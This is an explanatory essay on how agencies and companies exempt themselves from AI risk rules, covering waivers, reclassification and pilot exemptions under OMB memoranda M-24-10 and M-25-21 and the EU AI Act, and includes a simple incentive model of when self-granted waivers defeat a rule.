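# Self-granted waivers and exemptions in AI risk rules

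## What a self-granted exemption is and how to tell whether it weakens a rule

Since September 2026, the chief AI officer of the US Department of Homeland Security has had the power to waive any requirement in the department's own directive on artificial intelligence, including its prohibitions. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, who objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date.

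A self-granted exemption is a release from a rule, granted by the same body that the rule binds. It can take any legal form, and several of these forms are not called exemptions. Many rules on AI risk contain one because drafters cannot foresee every case, and the agency or company that runs a system usually knows it best. But that agency or company also bears the cost of complying. If it exempts itself often enough, the result is hollowing out, meaning that the rule formally remains in force but no longer constrains most of the risky cases it was meant to cover.

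### Who makes the rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, instructs the rest of the US executive branch through numbered memoranda. Its director, Russell Vought, signed the current memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) is addressed to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. It covers only the AI that agencies themselves develop, buy or use, and it gives the public no rights. It sets stricter requirements for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. For these systems, agencies must follow minimum practices that include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continuing monitoring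 and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system. Each agency also has a Chief AI Officer, who promotes the adoption of AI and may waive the minimum practices.

The EU's AI Act is a law that binds both companies and public authorities. The European Commission describes four tiers of risk. The top tier consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The second tier, high-risk systems, includes many used in hiring, policing and border control. These are legal but carry duties of risk assessment, good-quality data, logging, documentation and human oversight. The third tier carries only disclosure duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. The Act does not regulate the fourth tier, which covers everything else, from spam filters to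 video games. A system's tier depends more on its intended purpose than on its technology, so the same face-recognition software can fall into different tiers for different customers. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate set of rules.

Companies that build the most advanced models have also published rules for themselves, called safety policies, which set out the safeguards they will apply at each level of model capability. These policies typically use if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people with basic training make a biological weapon, the company must add stronger protections against misuse and theft before proceeding. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September of that year. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in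 May 2024 to publish one, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy.

These policies began as voluntary promises because they dealt with dangers that had not yet appeared and that no law addressed. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted a public commitment that would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy in a "race to the top", and expected that governments might later turn the practice into law. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, but the companies still choose most of the content. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an arrangement in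 which companies design their own risk practices and public bodies check their claims. California may soon want more. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, not the companies, set the baseline standards.

### Six routes out of a rule

An invented system shows how the routes differ. A border agency uses cameras and software at a land crossing to compare each traveller's face with a watchlist, and a second officer questions anyone who matches. In the United States this looks like high-impact AI, because OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes biometric identification in law enforcement. In the EU it would be high-risk, because the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* guidance gives live facial recognition at border crossings as an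 example.

When an agency uses a waiver, it accepts that the rule applies but excuses itself from one of the requirements in a specific case. Suppose proper testing would mean closing half the lanes for a month. Under the OMB memorandum, the Chief AI Officer may waive the test after finding in writing that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or increase the overall risk to safety or rights. The officer must base the finding on a risk assessment of that system, cannot delegate the decision, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The other minimum practices still apply to the cameras.

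An extension keeps the duty but postpones its deadline. The agency still says it will test the cameras, but six months later, and keeps them running in the meantime. An agency that renews the extension often enough has in effect waived the test. An extension granted by a higher authority is not self-granted. The largest recent example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission, the high-risk rules for biometrics and border control will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, so a watchlist camera at an EU crossing has sixteen more months without those duties. The Commission had asked for more time because the technical standards that companies need were late.

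A scope exclusion puts a whole class of systems or users outside the rule from the start. OMB's memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a category that US statute reserves for information systems with intelligence, military or similar functions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as quoted in a Verfassungsblog legal commentary, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If the border agency runs its face matching inside an intelligence service's computers, it may never have to ask for a waiver. Legislators or OMB wrote these exclusions, so on their face they are not self-granted. But someone still has to decide whether a particular watchlist serves national security or everyday policing, and the Verfassungsblog commentary stresses that national and public security are hard to separate in practice. When the agency makes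 that decision about its own system, the exclusion works much like a waiver, except that the agency has no paperwork to file.

Reclassification is a finding that the system does not belong in the category that triggers the duties. The border agency might argue that its cameras only suggest a match, and that the second officer, who looks at both photographs, makes the decision. An agency can find support in Vought's text both for and against the view that the software's output is still "a principal basis" for what happens to the traveller. A system may count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but according to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in one of the listed areas without being a principal basis for the outcome. When an agency official decides that a case presumed to be high-impact is not, the official must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing,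 and OMB sees the finding if it asks.

The AI Act has a comparable route, but there the provider, usually the company that developed the system, makes the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider may conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The provider must document the assessment, register the system, and show the documents to national authorities on request. It cannot use this route for a system that profiles people. How the provider describes the system matters. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* guide explains that checking a traveller's face against the traveller's own passport is unregulated because it compares one face with one document. Searching a crowd for faces on a list is different. If the border agency kept the watchlist and changed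 only its description of the tool, it would have escaped the rule. Actually switching to passport checks should not count as an escape, because that would change what the tool does.

A pilot exemption frees a trial of limited scale and duration from a rule's usual requirements. The border agency could run the cameras at two crossings and call this a pilot. OMB then asks for the Chief AI Officer's certification, for a chance to opt in or out "when possible", and for the minimum practices "where practicable". It sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 was stricter on this point. The European Commission says tests of high-risk systems in real conditions are limited to six months, renewable once. A market surveillance authority must approve the plan beforehand, but the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days.

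Finally, a body that writes its own rule can amend it. Suppose the border agency's own directive demands equal accuracy for travellers of every age and skin colour, and the cameras fail. If the agency deletes the demand, the cameras comply and it has no exemption to report. Because this route is open only to bodies that write their own rules, it matters most for companies' safety policies. All twelve policies that METR compared provide for their own revision. METR's *Published company policies* page traces Anthropic's policy through nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An amendment can also tighten a rule, and even one that loosens it may be an improvement in some ways. GovAI, a research institute, analysed the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argued that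 being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow, but warned that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse.

### How to measure hollowing out

A low number of waivers proves nothing by itself, though waivers are the obvious thing to count because agencies have to report them. The agency may comply everywhere, may have used any of the other five routes, or may be ignoring the rule without filing anything. Under the OMB memorandum, a waiver takes more paperwork than any other route because it requires a system-specific risk assessment, a yearly certification, and a report to OMB within 30 days. An agency that wants less work therefore has good reason to look first at whether its system is high-impact at all.

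A more useful measure is the share of risky systems that end up outside the rule, by any route. In the invented figures below, each agency runs 40 systems of the kind the rule was written to address.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | 1 | 6 |
| Reclassifications | 21 | 0 |
| Pilot exemptions | 5 | 0 |
| Scope exclusions | 3 | 0 |
| Systems still under the full rule | 10 | 34 |
| Share that left | 75% | 15% |

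Agency A has only one waiver and Agency B has six, but A's rate of exit is five times B's. Even B's 15% rate overstates its exits, because the six systems with waivers still have to meet every requirement that the agency did not waive.

The rate of exit should be calculated over all the systems that pose the risk, whatever label the agency has given them. Suppose that A publishes a list of its high-impact systems but leaves out everything it has reclassified, excluded or put into a pilot. If the list has 11 entries, one of them with a waiver, A's rate of exit appears to be 9%, which is better than B's. The full number of systems is often difficult to find. US intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory of their AI, and the Department of Defense need not list individual uses, so there may be no public number for some of the most consequential systems. Amendments cause a similar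 problem because they narrow the rule without counting as exits, so finding them requires comparing the current text with older versions.

The next thing to establish is what share of exits someone outside the body reviews. Notifying an outsider of an exit is a weaker check than needing the outsider's approval. Under Vought's memorandum, an agency notifies OMB after granting a waiver and does not need OMB's agreement. The memorandum also calls for an independent reviewer of each impact assessment, but that person works inside the agency. By contrast, according to the European Commission, the AI Act requires a judge or an independent authority to authorise each police use of real-time facial recognition in a public place. In urgent cases police can seek approval within 24 hours, and they must delete the data if it is refused. Company policies fall between the two. Anthropic, for example, now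 requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, but it chooses the experts itself.

An exemption also weakens a rule more when the systems that leave are the more dangerous ones. Agency B's six exits would be more serious than Agency A's 30 if B's were the six systems that can get a traveller detained and A's were all programs that estimate the length of a queue. This is the hardest of the three measures to apply, because an exit often releases a system from the tests that would have shown how dangerous it is. Without those tests, a reviewer has to judge by the system's purpose, the number of people it affects and what happens to someone when it is wrong. Even a small error rate can affect many people. If the border cameras scan 20,000 travellers a day and wrongly match one in a thousand, they send 20 people a day to a second officer for no reason.

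## Theory: why rules contain waivers and when self-granting defeats them

### The case for a way out

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases in which following it does not serve its purpose. For example, a rule that makes border agencies test face-matching cameras for a month may suit nearly every crossing but be a mistake at one where a flood has closed the staffed lanes.

One alternative to a rule with a waiver is a standard. A rule fixes in advance what people must do ("test for 30 days"), whereas a standard states an aim and leaves the judgment to whoever applies it ("test adequately"). Standards fit unusual cases better, but nobody knows beforehand exactly what a standard requires, and an agency that interprets one for itself can usually find that it has complied. A rule with a waiver is a compromise in which the fixed requirement governs ordinary cases and someone has to openly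 declare any exception.

US federal law is full of such compromises. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), in *Unrules*, counted the words in federal statutes and regulations and found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They defend many of these exceptions. In one of their examples, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let Google run a radar-based motion sensor at a higher power than its interference rules allowed, partly because touchless controls would help people with disabilities. The FCC first concluded that the sensor was unlikely to disturb other users of the spectrum, so the waiver did very little to undermine the rule's purpose.

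Judges have argued that exceptions also protect the rule itself. WAIT, a Chicago radio station, had to go silent at sunset because the FCC reserved its frequency at night for stations that could reach remote areas. Its owners asked for a waiver to broadcast at night with an antenna that would point the signal away from those areas, and the FCC rejected the application. In *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969), the D.C. Circuit majority sent the case back for the FCC to explain its decision better. The FCC had objected that the station's plan would break the rule, which is true of every waiver request. The judges wrote that a rule is more likely to be undercut if it takes no account of hardship, and that a "limited safety valve" allows an agency to apply the rule more strictly to everyone else. They added that they were not inviting the "evisceration of a rule by waivers".

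Rules also contain waivers to allow for emergencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, notes in its 2017 recommendations, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, that unforeseen events can make compliance impossible.

Some rules might never be written if they could not be waived. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) distinguishes two sizes of waiver. A little waiver covers rare exceptions, such as when the Secretary of Agriculture lets exporters ship uninspected grain in an emergency. A big waiver lets an agency set aside a law's central requirements. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, the Secretary of Education could release states from most of the Act's requirements, including some of the best known. Barron and Rakoff think Congress is more willing to write detailed requirements when it knows an agency can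 lift them if they go wrong. Those details then give everyone a definite baseline for judging the agency's alternative. They concede that Congress can abuse this power to delegate by taking credit for a rule it expects never to take effect. To address this, they would treat the original rule as the default, so that an agency must explain why a waiver would serve the rule's purposes better.

### When the applicant is also the judge

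In most of these examples, one party asks for relief and another decides. The main dangers are favouritism and leverage. *Government by Waiver*, an essay published by National Affairs, warns that people who depend on an official's favour can hardly oppose that official. *Federalizing Education by Waiver?* describes how the Secretary of Education offered states relief in 2011 on condition that they adopt policies that had stalled in Congress. The states had little choice, because 80% of their schools faced penalties. A body that waives its own duties is both applicant and decision-maker, so it cannot use the waiver to pressure another applicant and is more likely to be too lenient.

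The objection to self-granted waivers goes back to Roman law. Orth (2023) cites the Corpus Juris Civilis for the maxim that no man can be judge in his own cause. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim "a misleading half-truth". He argues that public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers, and sometimes should, because impartiality is only one of the things a good institution needs. That seems right, so the maxim cannot settle the matter alone. An outside judge may be too slow for an emergency or know too little about the system.

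The usual argument for letting an agency decide is its expertise, and that argument has weakened. Barron and Rakoff based their defence of big waiver on the work of James Landis, a champion of the regulatory agencies of the 1930s. Sagy (2014), in *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, replied that Landis's case depended on trust in administrators' expertise, a trust that later scholars widely discredited. Sagy proposes basing the defence on dialogue between the branches of government instead. Barron and Rakoff accept that the old faith in experts has gone. The dispute matters more for self-granted exemptions than for the education waivers that prompted it. When the Secretary of Education deals with a state, at least two institutions are involved. An agency that exempts itself can skip the dialogue, leaving expertise as the only justification.

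Barron and Rakoff's example of bad drafting is a self-granted waiver in the REAL ID Act of 2005. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set aside any legal requirement when the Secretary decides this is necessary to build border barriers quickly. The Secretary must publish the decision but need not explain it, and courts may hear only constitutional challenges. According to Coglianese and colleagues, the department waived more than two dozen laws, including those requiring environmental reviews. Some new sections of the wall then worsened flooding in the desert's rainy season, and officials had to leave gates open to let the water through.

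### A model of the wrong waiver

The department at least felt some of the consequences of that waiver. Often an agency feels very few, and a small model shows why this matters. Let c be the cost to an agency of following a requirement. Let H be the expected harm if it does not, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The agency bears only a share s of that harm, perhaps through lawsuits or bad publicity, and the people on whom it uses the system bear the rest. If it looks only to its own interests, the agency waives when

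c > sH

but society as a whole gains from a waiver only when

c > H.

If c = 50, H = 200 and s = 0.1, the agency weighs a cost of 50 against its own share of the harm, 0.1 × 200 = 20, and waives the rule. Society saves 50 but loses 200, a net loss of 150. With the same H and s, the agency will make this mistake whenever c is between 20 and 200.

If the agency loses nothing by waiving the requirement, the rule has no effect in this model, because the agency follows it only when c is below 20, and in those cases it would have taken the precaution anyway. This weakens the argument that exits help get rules adopted, since a rule that passes only because the agency loses nothing by using its exit adds no protection.

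The same arithmetic explains why some commitments are weakest when a company would lose the most by keeping them. Suppose an AI company sincerely promises to delay a model until certain safeguards are ready. While it would lose 15 by delaying, it keeps the promise without any pressure. Then a rival's launch raises that loss to 50. The safeguards would still prevent 200 in harm, but a company that can release itself from the promise now has a reason to do so.

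Requiring paperwork for a waiver helps a little. If the agency must complete a risk assessment and a report that together cost it p, it waives the rule only when c exceeds sH + p. In the first example, p would have to reach 30 to change the decision.

Waivers become more likely when the same official both promotes and polices a technology. If launching a system on time brings the official a benefit b, such as praise from superiors, then a waiver becomes attractive when c + b exceeds sH. With b = 15 and sH = 20, the official will waive a requirement that costs 10, because 25 is more than 20. Without b, the agency would have complied. This can happen without bad faith, because the same official also estimates H, and someone whose job is to spread AI may honestly expect less to go wrong.

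Chief AI Officers in US agencies hold both jobs. OMB's previous memorandum, like its current one, let them grant waivers and decide whether AI was a principal basis for a decision. In a 2024 interview with Federal News Network, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, criticised the discretion this gave them, calling the criteria "highly subjective and potentially also overbroad". He worried most about law enforcement agencies. Much of the harm from a bad decision there falls on people outside the agency, so s is likely to be low.

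### What an outside reviewer changes

Suppose an outsider checks waivers after the agency has granted them, detects a bad one with probability q and imposes a penalty F. A bad waiver now costs the agency sH + qF on average, so it complies when

qF > c − sH.

With the numbers above, the error disappears once qF is greater than 50 − 20 = 30. At exactly 30 the agency is indifferent. The penalty must exceed 60 if the reviewer catches half of all bad waivers, and 300 if the reviewer catches a tenth. These figures assume that compliance costs 50. The temptation to waive grows with c, and among bad waivers it is greatest when c is just below 200, so deterring all of them takes a qF of 180.

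Large penalties can deter justified waivers if the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose compliance would cost 250, so a waiver is justified. The reviewer wrongly condemns four in ten justified waivers, and the penalty is 600. The agency then expects a waiver to cost it 260, which is 20 plus an expected penalty of 240. It complies instead, as it would under the over-inclusive rule with no waiver, and society spends 250 to avoid a harm of 200.

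Courts are often poorly suited to the job. As Coglianese and colleagues explain, whoever receives an exemption has no reason to challenge it, and third parties often struggle to show that they have standing, the legal right to sue. Judges are also more likely to leave the decision to the agency when a law says only that it "may waive" a requirement. Both obstacles lower q in the model.

Requiring approval in advance reduces bad waivers even without a penalty. If the reviewer refuses 80% of bad requests, the agency loses little by asking but gets only a fifth of the bad waivers it requests, and the expected loss to society falls from 150 to 30. A reviewer who saw the waiver only after it was granted, and could neither punish the agency nor reverse the waiver, would have prevented none of that loss.

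This assumes that the agency knows H, but often it does not. If it believes the expected harm is 40 when the true figure is 200, it will waive a requirement costing 50 even if it bears all the harm itself. A penalty for bad waivers may not deter it, because it thinks this one is good. If the waiver exempts it from testing, it also removes the tests that could have revealed the mistake.

### How small exits add up

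Several ways around a rule can each look minor but together remove most of its effect. For example, if agencies run 100 risky systems and reclassify 20, call 10 pilots and waive requirements for 5, with no overlap, 65 remain under the full rule. If only 30% of those comply fully, about 20 of the original 100 systems have all the rule's safeguards, even though the official waiver count is only 5.

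The next table shows how the result changes if different gaps are closed, assuming that systems brought back under the rule also comply 30% of the time. That rate may be too high, because agencies have the most reason to exempt the systems that are hardest to make compliant.

| Change | Systems in full compliance, per 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| No waivers | 21 |
| No reclassification | 25.5 |
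| No exits of any kind | 30 |
| Same exits, but all 65 remaining systems comply | 65 |

Abolishing the waiver clause protects only 1.5 more systems. Closing every exit protects 10.5 more, and getting the remaining agencies to comply protects 45.5 more. If 90% of the remaining systems complied, the order of the last two would reverse, with closing every exit adding 31.5 and full compliance only 6.5. An estimate of the harm done by exemptions therefore needs a compliance rate as well as a count of exits.

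US medical device rules show how widely an exception can be used. High-risk devices are supposed to be reviewed for safety and effectiveness, but a manufacturer can take a shorter route by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already approved. Only about 1% of devices enter the market through the full review, according to a 2011 report cited by Coglianese and colleagues. Devices from the shorter route accounted for 70% of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009. This shows that the exception covers products that can do serious damage, though it doesn't prove that the shorter route is more dangerous, since far more devices take it.

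Case-by-case exemptions can spread in the same way. Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that federal officials had come to routinely grant certain deepwater drilling exemptions, mostly from rules on testing blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. Officials had approved some of these exemptions only days before the explosion. Coglianese and colleagues blame this kind of drift partly on short-sightedness, because the applicant's difficulty is immediate while the danger is distant and uncertain. Critics have made similar complaints about NASA's flight waivers and the EU's pesticide derogations.

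Many similar waivers can also mean that the rule is wrong. ACUS advises an agency that has approved many of them to consider revising the regulation. Revising a public regulation normally involves notice and public comment, so outsiders get a say they may not have had on the individual waivers. A company can revise its own safety policy without notice or public comment.

### Which safeguard repairs which failure

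Scholars and advisers have proposed several limits on waivers. Outside approval addresses the gap between sH and H, because the person deciding no longer saves the cost of compliance. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, for example, states had to apply to the Secretary for waivers. Coglianese and colleagues favour checks after the fact, suggesting independent audits of agencies' records and arguing that courts should review exemptions as readily as new obligations. Both would raise q, but they need to be backed by a penalty or a power to reverse the waiver. Outside approval also works badly if the approver has the same mission as the applicant, since an office that wants faster adoption of AI may weigh the harm much as the agency does.

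Requiring written reasons is meant to prevent careless estimates. The D.C. Circuit wanted agencies to grant waivers under a stated standard and to explain them in published opinions. Barron and Rakoff say the explanation should show that the law's core purposes will fare better with the waiver than without it. Under that test, "we needed to move quickly" is not enough unless speed serves the rule's purpose. But an agency that gains from a waiver can still write a persuasive memo, so written reasons help most when someone outside the agency has the time and knowledge to check them.

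Publication helps the people who bear the other 90% of the harm in the example. Businesses seeking exemptions are usually better organised than the scattered public that loses from them, and few people can object to an exemption they don't know about. Coglianese and colleagues therefore want every agency to keep an online list of the exemptions it grants. They admit that agencies have little incentive to keep such lists complete, and suggest possible stronger measures, including personal liability for officials who deliberately withhold entries. But publication has limits. Everyone could read the border-wall waivers, yet the Secretary did not have to explain them and the courts could do almost nothing about them.

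Expiry dates keep waivers from outlasting the reasons for them. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a waiver lasted up to four years, and the Secretary could extend it only after finding that it had been effective. Waivers under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, initially last five years. ACUS recommends only that an agency announce how long a waiver will last, even if it will last indefinitely. An expiry date matters little if the official who granted the waiver can renew it without new evidence. OMB's yearly certification is vulnerable to this problem because Chief AI Officers certify their own waivers.

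Requirements that nobody can waive protect commitments from short-term pressure. The No Child Left Behind Act listed ten kinds of requirements that could not be waived, including civil rights requirements and parental participation. In the Federal News Network interview, Toh argued that AI impact assessments should be treated the same way, since an agency that skips one does not know what risk it has accepted. A fixed requirement may be impossible to meet in an emergency, so Toh proposed a shorter assessment at the start and a fuller one when the pressure has eased. That seems sensible, although somebody must make sure that the second assessment happens.

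Most of these proposals apply only to waivers. Coglianese and colleagues would make agencies explain, when they issue a rule, which groups they have left out. This would expose exclusions in the original text but not an agency's later finding that its own system falls outside the category. In the example of 100 systems, stricter conditions on waivers might lead agencies to reclassify the five systems that now have them. Those systems would then lose even the safeguards that the waivers left in place.

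## Waiver clauses in US federal AI guidance

OMB has issued two sets of rules for agencies' use of AI, in March 2024 and April 2025. The waiver clause hardly changed, but reclassification became much easier. An official who doesn't want to apply the minimum practices to a system can now either use a waiver, which requires a risk assessment and a report to OMB, or reclassify the system, which requires a written note to the agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO).

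### The 2024 memorandum

Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The current memorandum, M-25-21, replaced this earlier one, known as M-24-10, but kept much of its text.

Under M-24-10, a CAIO could waive a practice on the same two grounds as today. The first, that following the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, can be a good reason. Suppose a veterans' hospital has software that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse, and the required test would mean switching it off for two weeks. Patients might die in that time, so skipping the test could be safer.

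The second ground, an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations, did not require the CAIO to find that anyone would be safer. The CAIO had to base the finding on a risk assessment of the system, but Young did not require the CAIO to show that the risk was smaller than the impediment. In the earlier model's terms, a CAIO could waive a practice because the cost of compliance, c, was large, regardless of the expected harm, H. "Unacceptable" could fairly be read to require weighing the impediment against the harm, but each CAIO decides whether to read it that way. Vought kept both grounds word for word in 2025 and defined neither "unacceptable impediment" nor "critical agency operations".

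M-24-10 already required much the same paperwork for a waiver as the current guidance does, including a personal decision by the CAIO, a report to OMB within 30 days and a yearly certification. The CAIO also had to keep a central list of waivers and reassess a waiver if the system or its use changed significantly, and the agency had to publish a summary of each one. A footnote let a single waiver cover a group of closely related systems with substantially identical risks, so a count of waivers could understate the number of systems exempted.

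An agency that just needed more time could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, the only form of relief that OMB itself granted or refused. The agency had to explain in detail why it could not comply, how it was managing the risks in the meantime, and how it would meet every requirement. It had to apply before 15 October 2024, about six weeks ahead of the deadline, and OMB would not renew an extension.

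The final text of M-24-10 was stricter about waivers and extensions than the draft OMB published for comment in 2023. In the draft, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the system, unless conditions changed. The final text added the yearly certification, the public summary and the ban on delegation. It also capped extensions at one year, whereas the draft had offered them for a "limited and defined duration". But it gave agencies more time to comply, moving the deadline from 1 August to 1 December 2024.

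OMB also changed the test for which systems the rule covered. In the draft, OMB presumed that AI was covered if an agency used it to "control or meaningfully influence" decisions on a long list of subjects, from bail to mortgage underwriting. In the final text, Young told agencies to consider whether a system's output served as a principal basis for a decision. A risk score can meaningfully influence a parole officer who also reads the file and interviews the prisoner, but an agency could still argue that the score was not a principal basis for the outcome. The change gave agencies a stronger argument that they didn't need a waiver, even as OMB tightened the conditions for one.

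### Reclassification under M-25-21

M-24-10 regulated reclassification almost as strictly as waivers. If a system's purpose was on OMB's list of presumed cases, only the CAIO could find that the system fell outside the definition. The CAIO needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days. The agency then had to certify the finding every year.

Vought removed most of this in section 4(a) of M-25-21. "An appropriate agency official", who could be the person running the system, can now make the finding. The official's written notice to the CAIO replaces the risk assessment and the 30-day report, and nobody has to certify the finding again the following year. The CAIO can revisit the finding at any time and decide that the system is high-impact. That is a real check, but it works only if the CAIO has time to read these notices and a reason to object.

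The wording of the presumption may let agencies treat some systems as not high-impact without even giving notice. Section 4(a) refers to categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but section 6, which lists them, applies the presumption only to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". An official could therefore reason that a face-matching tool only assists a human officer, so the presumption doesn't apply and no notice is needed. Section 4(a) seems to call for a written notice in this situation, and that is the more natural reading of the two sections together, but the circular wording gives an agency an argument for not providing one.

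In section 7 of the memorandum, however, Vought counts the risks of an AI system even when it "merely informs" a decision. That section helps agencies understand how AI causes risk but does not define high-impact AI, so an official who relies on the principal-basis test can disregard it.

The memorandum is also inconsistent about what agencies must report to OMB. Under section 4(a), agencies give OMB their reclassifications on request. A table of deadlines at the end requires them to report "any determinations and waivers" to OMB, but the paragraph it cites covers only waivers. OMB settled the question in practice with its later reporting instructions, which include a form for waivers but not for reclassifications.

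### Pilots, waivers and the missing extension

The pilot exemption was new in 2025. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, with strong monitoring and safeguards, but trials on members of the public still had to follow the minimum practices. It exempted agencies only when they were evaluating a product they might buy or testing a system in controlled conditions.

M-25-21 sets four conditions for an exempt pilot. The pilot must be limited in size and time, and the CAIO must certify it, with the agency tracking the certification centrally. The other two conditions, giving people the chance to opt in or out and following the minimum practices, apply only when the agency finds them feasible. The CAIO can certify a pilot without a risk assessment and does not have to report it to OMB within 30 days.

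The exemption covers only pilots "for a proposed AI use case", so an agency should not be able to claim it by relabeling a system already in full use as a pilot. But section 4(a) does not prevent a long pilot, or a second one after the first.

The waiver clause itself is almost unchanged. Vought lets the CAIO waive "one or more" of the requirements, so a CAIO could in principle waive all seven for the same system. If the CAIO waives the impact assessment, which is one of the seven, the risk assessment that supports the waiver may be the only written analysis of what the system could do to people.

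Agencies will often not need a waiver, because several of the practices contain their own qualifications. They must carry out periodic testing and human review "where feasible", provide a fail-safe "when practicable", and offer people an appeal "when appropriate". An agency that decides an appeal would not be appropriate has complied, on its own reading, and does not have to report the decision to OMB or publish a summary. These qualifications are reasonable in themselves, since a system that opens a dam's floodgates does not need an appeal process, but they leave the same judgment to the agency as a waiver does.

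Section 4(a) of M-25-21 does not provide for extensions. An agency that was not ready by the new deadline of 3 April 2026 had to stop using the system, waive the missing practice or find another way out of the requirement. However, M-25-21 itself gave every agency more time. The new deadline was four months after 1 December 2025, when the longest extension available under M-24-10 would have ended. Agencies that had never asked for an extension got sixteen months beyond the original deadline.

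The following table sets out the routes in both memoranda.

| Route | Who decides | On what ground | How long it lasts | Who learns of it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification, M-24-10 | CAIO personally | A documented risk assessment shows that the system does not meet the definition | No limit; yearly certification | OMB within 30 days; the public, in summary | CAIO |
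| Reclassification, M-25-21 | "An appropriate agency official" | The system does not meet the definition | No limit; no certification | CAIO in writing; OMB on request; the public, in summary | CAIO |
| Extension, M-24-10 | OMB | The agency cannot feasibly comply by the deadline | Up to one year, not renewable | OMB, through the agency's request | No clause on this |
| Extension, M-25-21 | No such route | – | – | – | – |
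| Pilot, M-24-10 | No exemption for real-world trials | – | – | – | – |
| Pilot, M-25-21 | CAIO | Limited scale and duration, with opt-outs and minimum practices where possible | "Limited", with no number | The agency's central records | No clause on this |
| Waiver, both memoranda | CAIO personally | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | No limit; yearly certification | OMB within 30 days; the public, in summary | CAIO |

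### What OMB and the public can do about a waiver

Agencies do not need OMB's approval to grant a waiver under M-25-21, and no clause lets OMB cancel one. OMB can ask questions, and an agency has reason to avoid displeasing OMB, which also reviews its budget. The 30-day report therefore probably discourages some careless waivers. In terms of the earlier model, the report raises the chance of detection, q, but the memorandum sets no penalty, F, for a bad waiver.

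OMB, which reads the waivers, also favors AI adoption. Vought tells agencies to be "forward-leaning" about AI and to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks, and OMB chairs the council of CAIOs that coordinates federal AI use.

The memorandum gives the public no rights, so if an untested camera wrongly matches a traveller to a watchlist, the traveller cannot use the memorandum to enforce the testing requirement in court, whether or not the CAIO waived it. The traveller may still have a claim under privacy or discrimination law, because a waiver exempts the agency only from OMB's practices, not from statutes.

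Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the 30-day report is an online form that a CAIO must also complete after revoking a waiver. Agencies also had to post a summary of each active waiver, with its justification, on their websites by 3 April 2026. Because this requirement covered only active waivers, agencies did not have to post any that a CAIO had granted and revoked before the posting date, although OMB would have a record of them.

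Agencies may withhold a system from their public inventories if disclosure would conflict with the law or with government-wide policy, for example because the information is exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. OMB does not allow an agency to withhold a system merely to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation of law. If a withheld system has a waiver, the agency must still publish how many withheld systems have at least one waived practice and how many practices it has waived for each. For example, if an agency had waived one of the seven practices for one withheld system, two for a second and four for a third, the public would learn those numbers, but not what the systems do, which practices the agency waived or why.

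The Department of Defense must also report its waivers, although it does not have to publish an inventory. The only exemptions from reporting waivers are for the intelligence agencies and, under a separate exclusion, national security systems.

Reclassifications, which are findings that a presumed case is not covered, get much less attention than waivers. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to submit a form for every active reclassification and to post the full list online. M-25-21 still requires a public summary of each one, with detailed instructions to follow from OMB, but the 2025 instructions don't cover these summaries. An agency that publishes its waivers but not its reclassifications has therefore followed the instructions, though it has arguably violated the memorandum.

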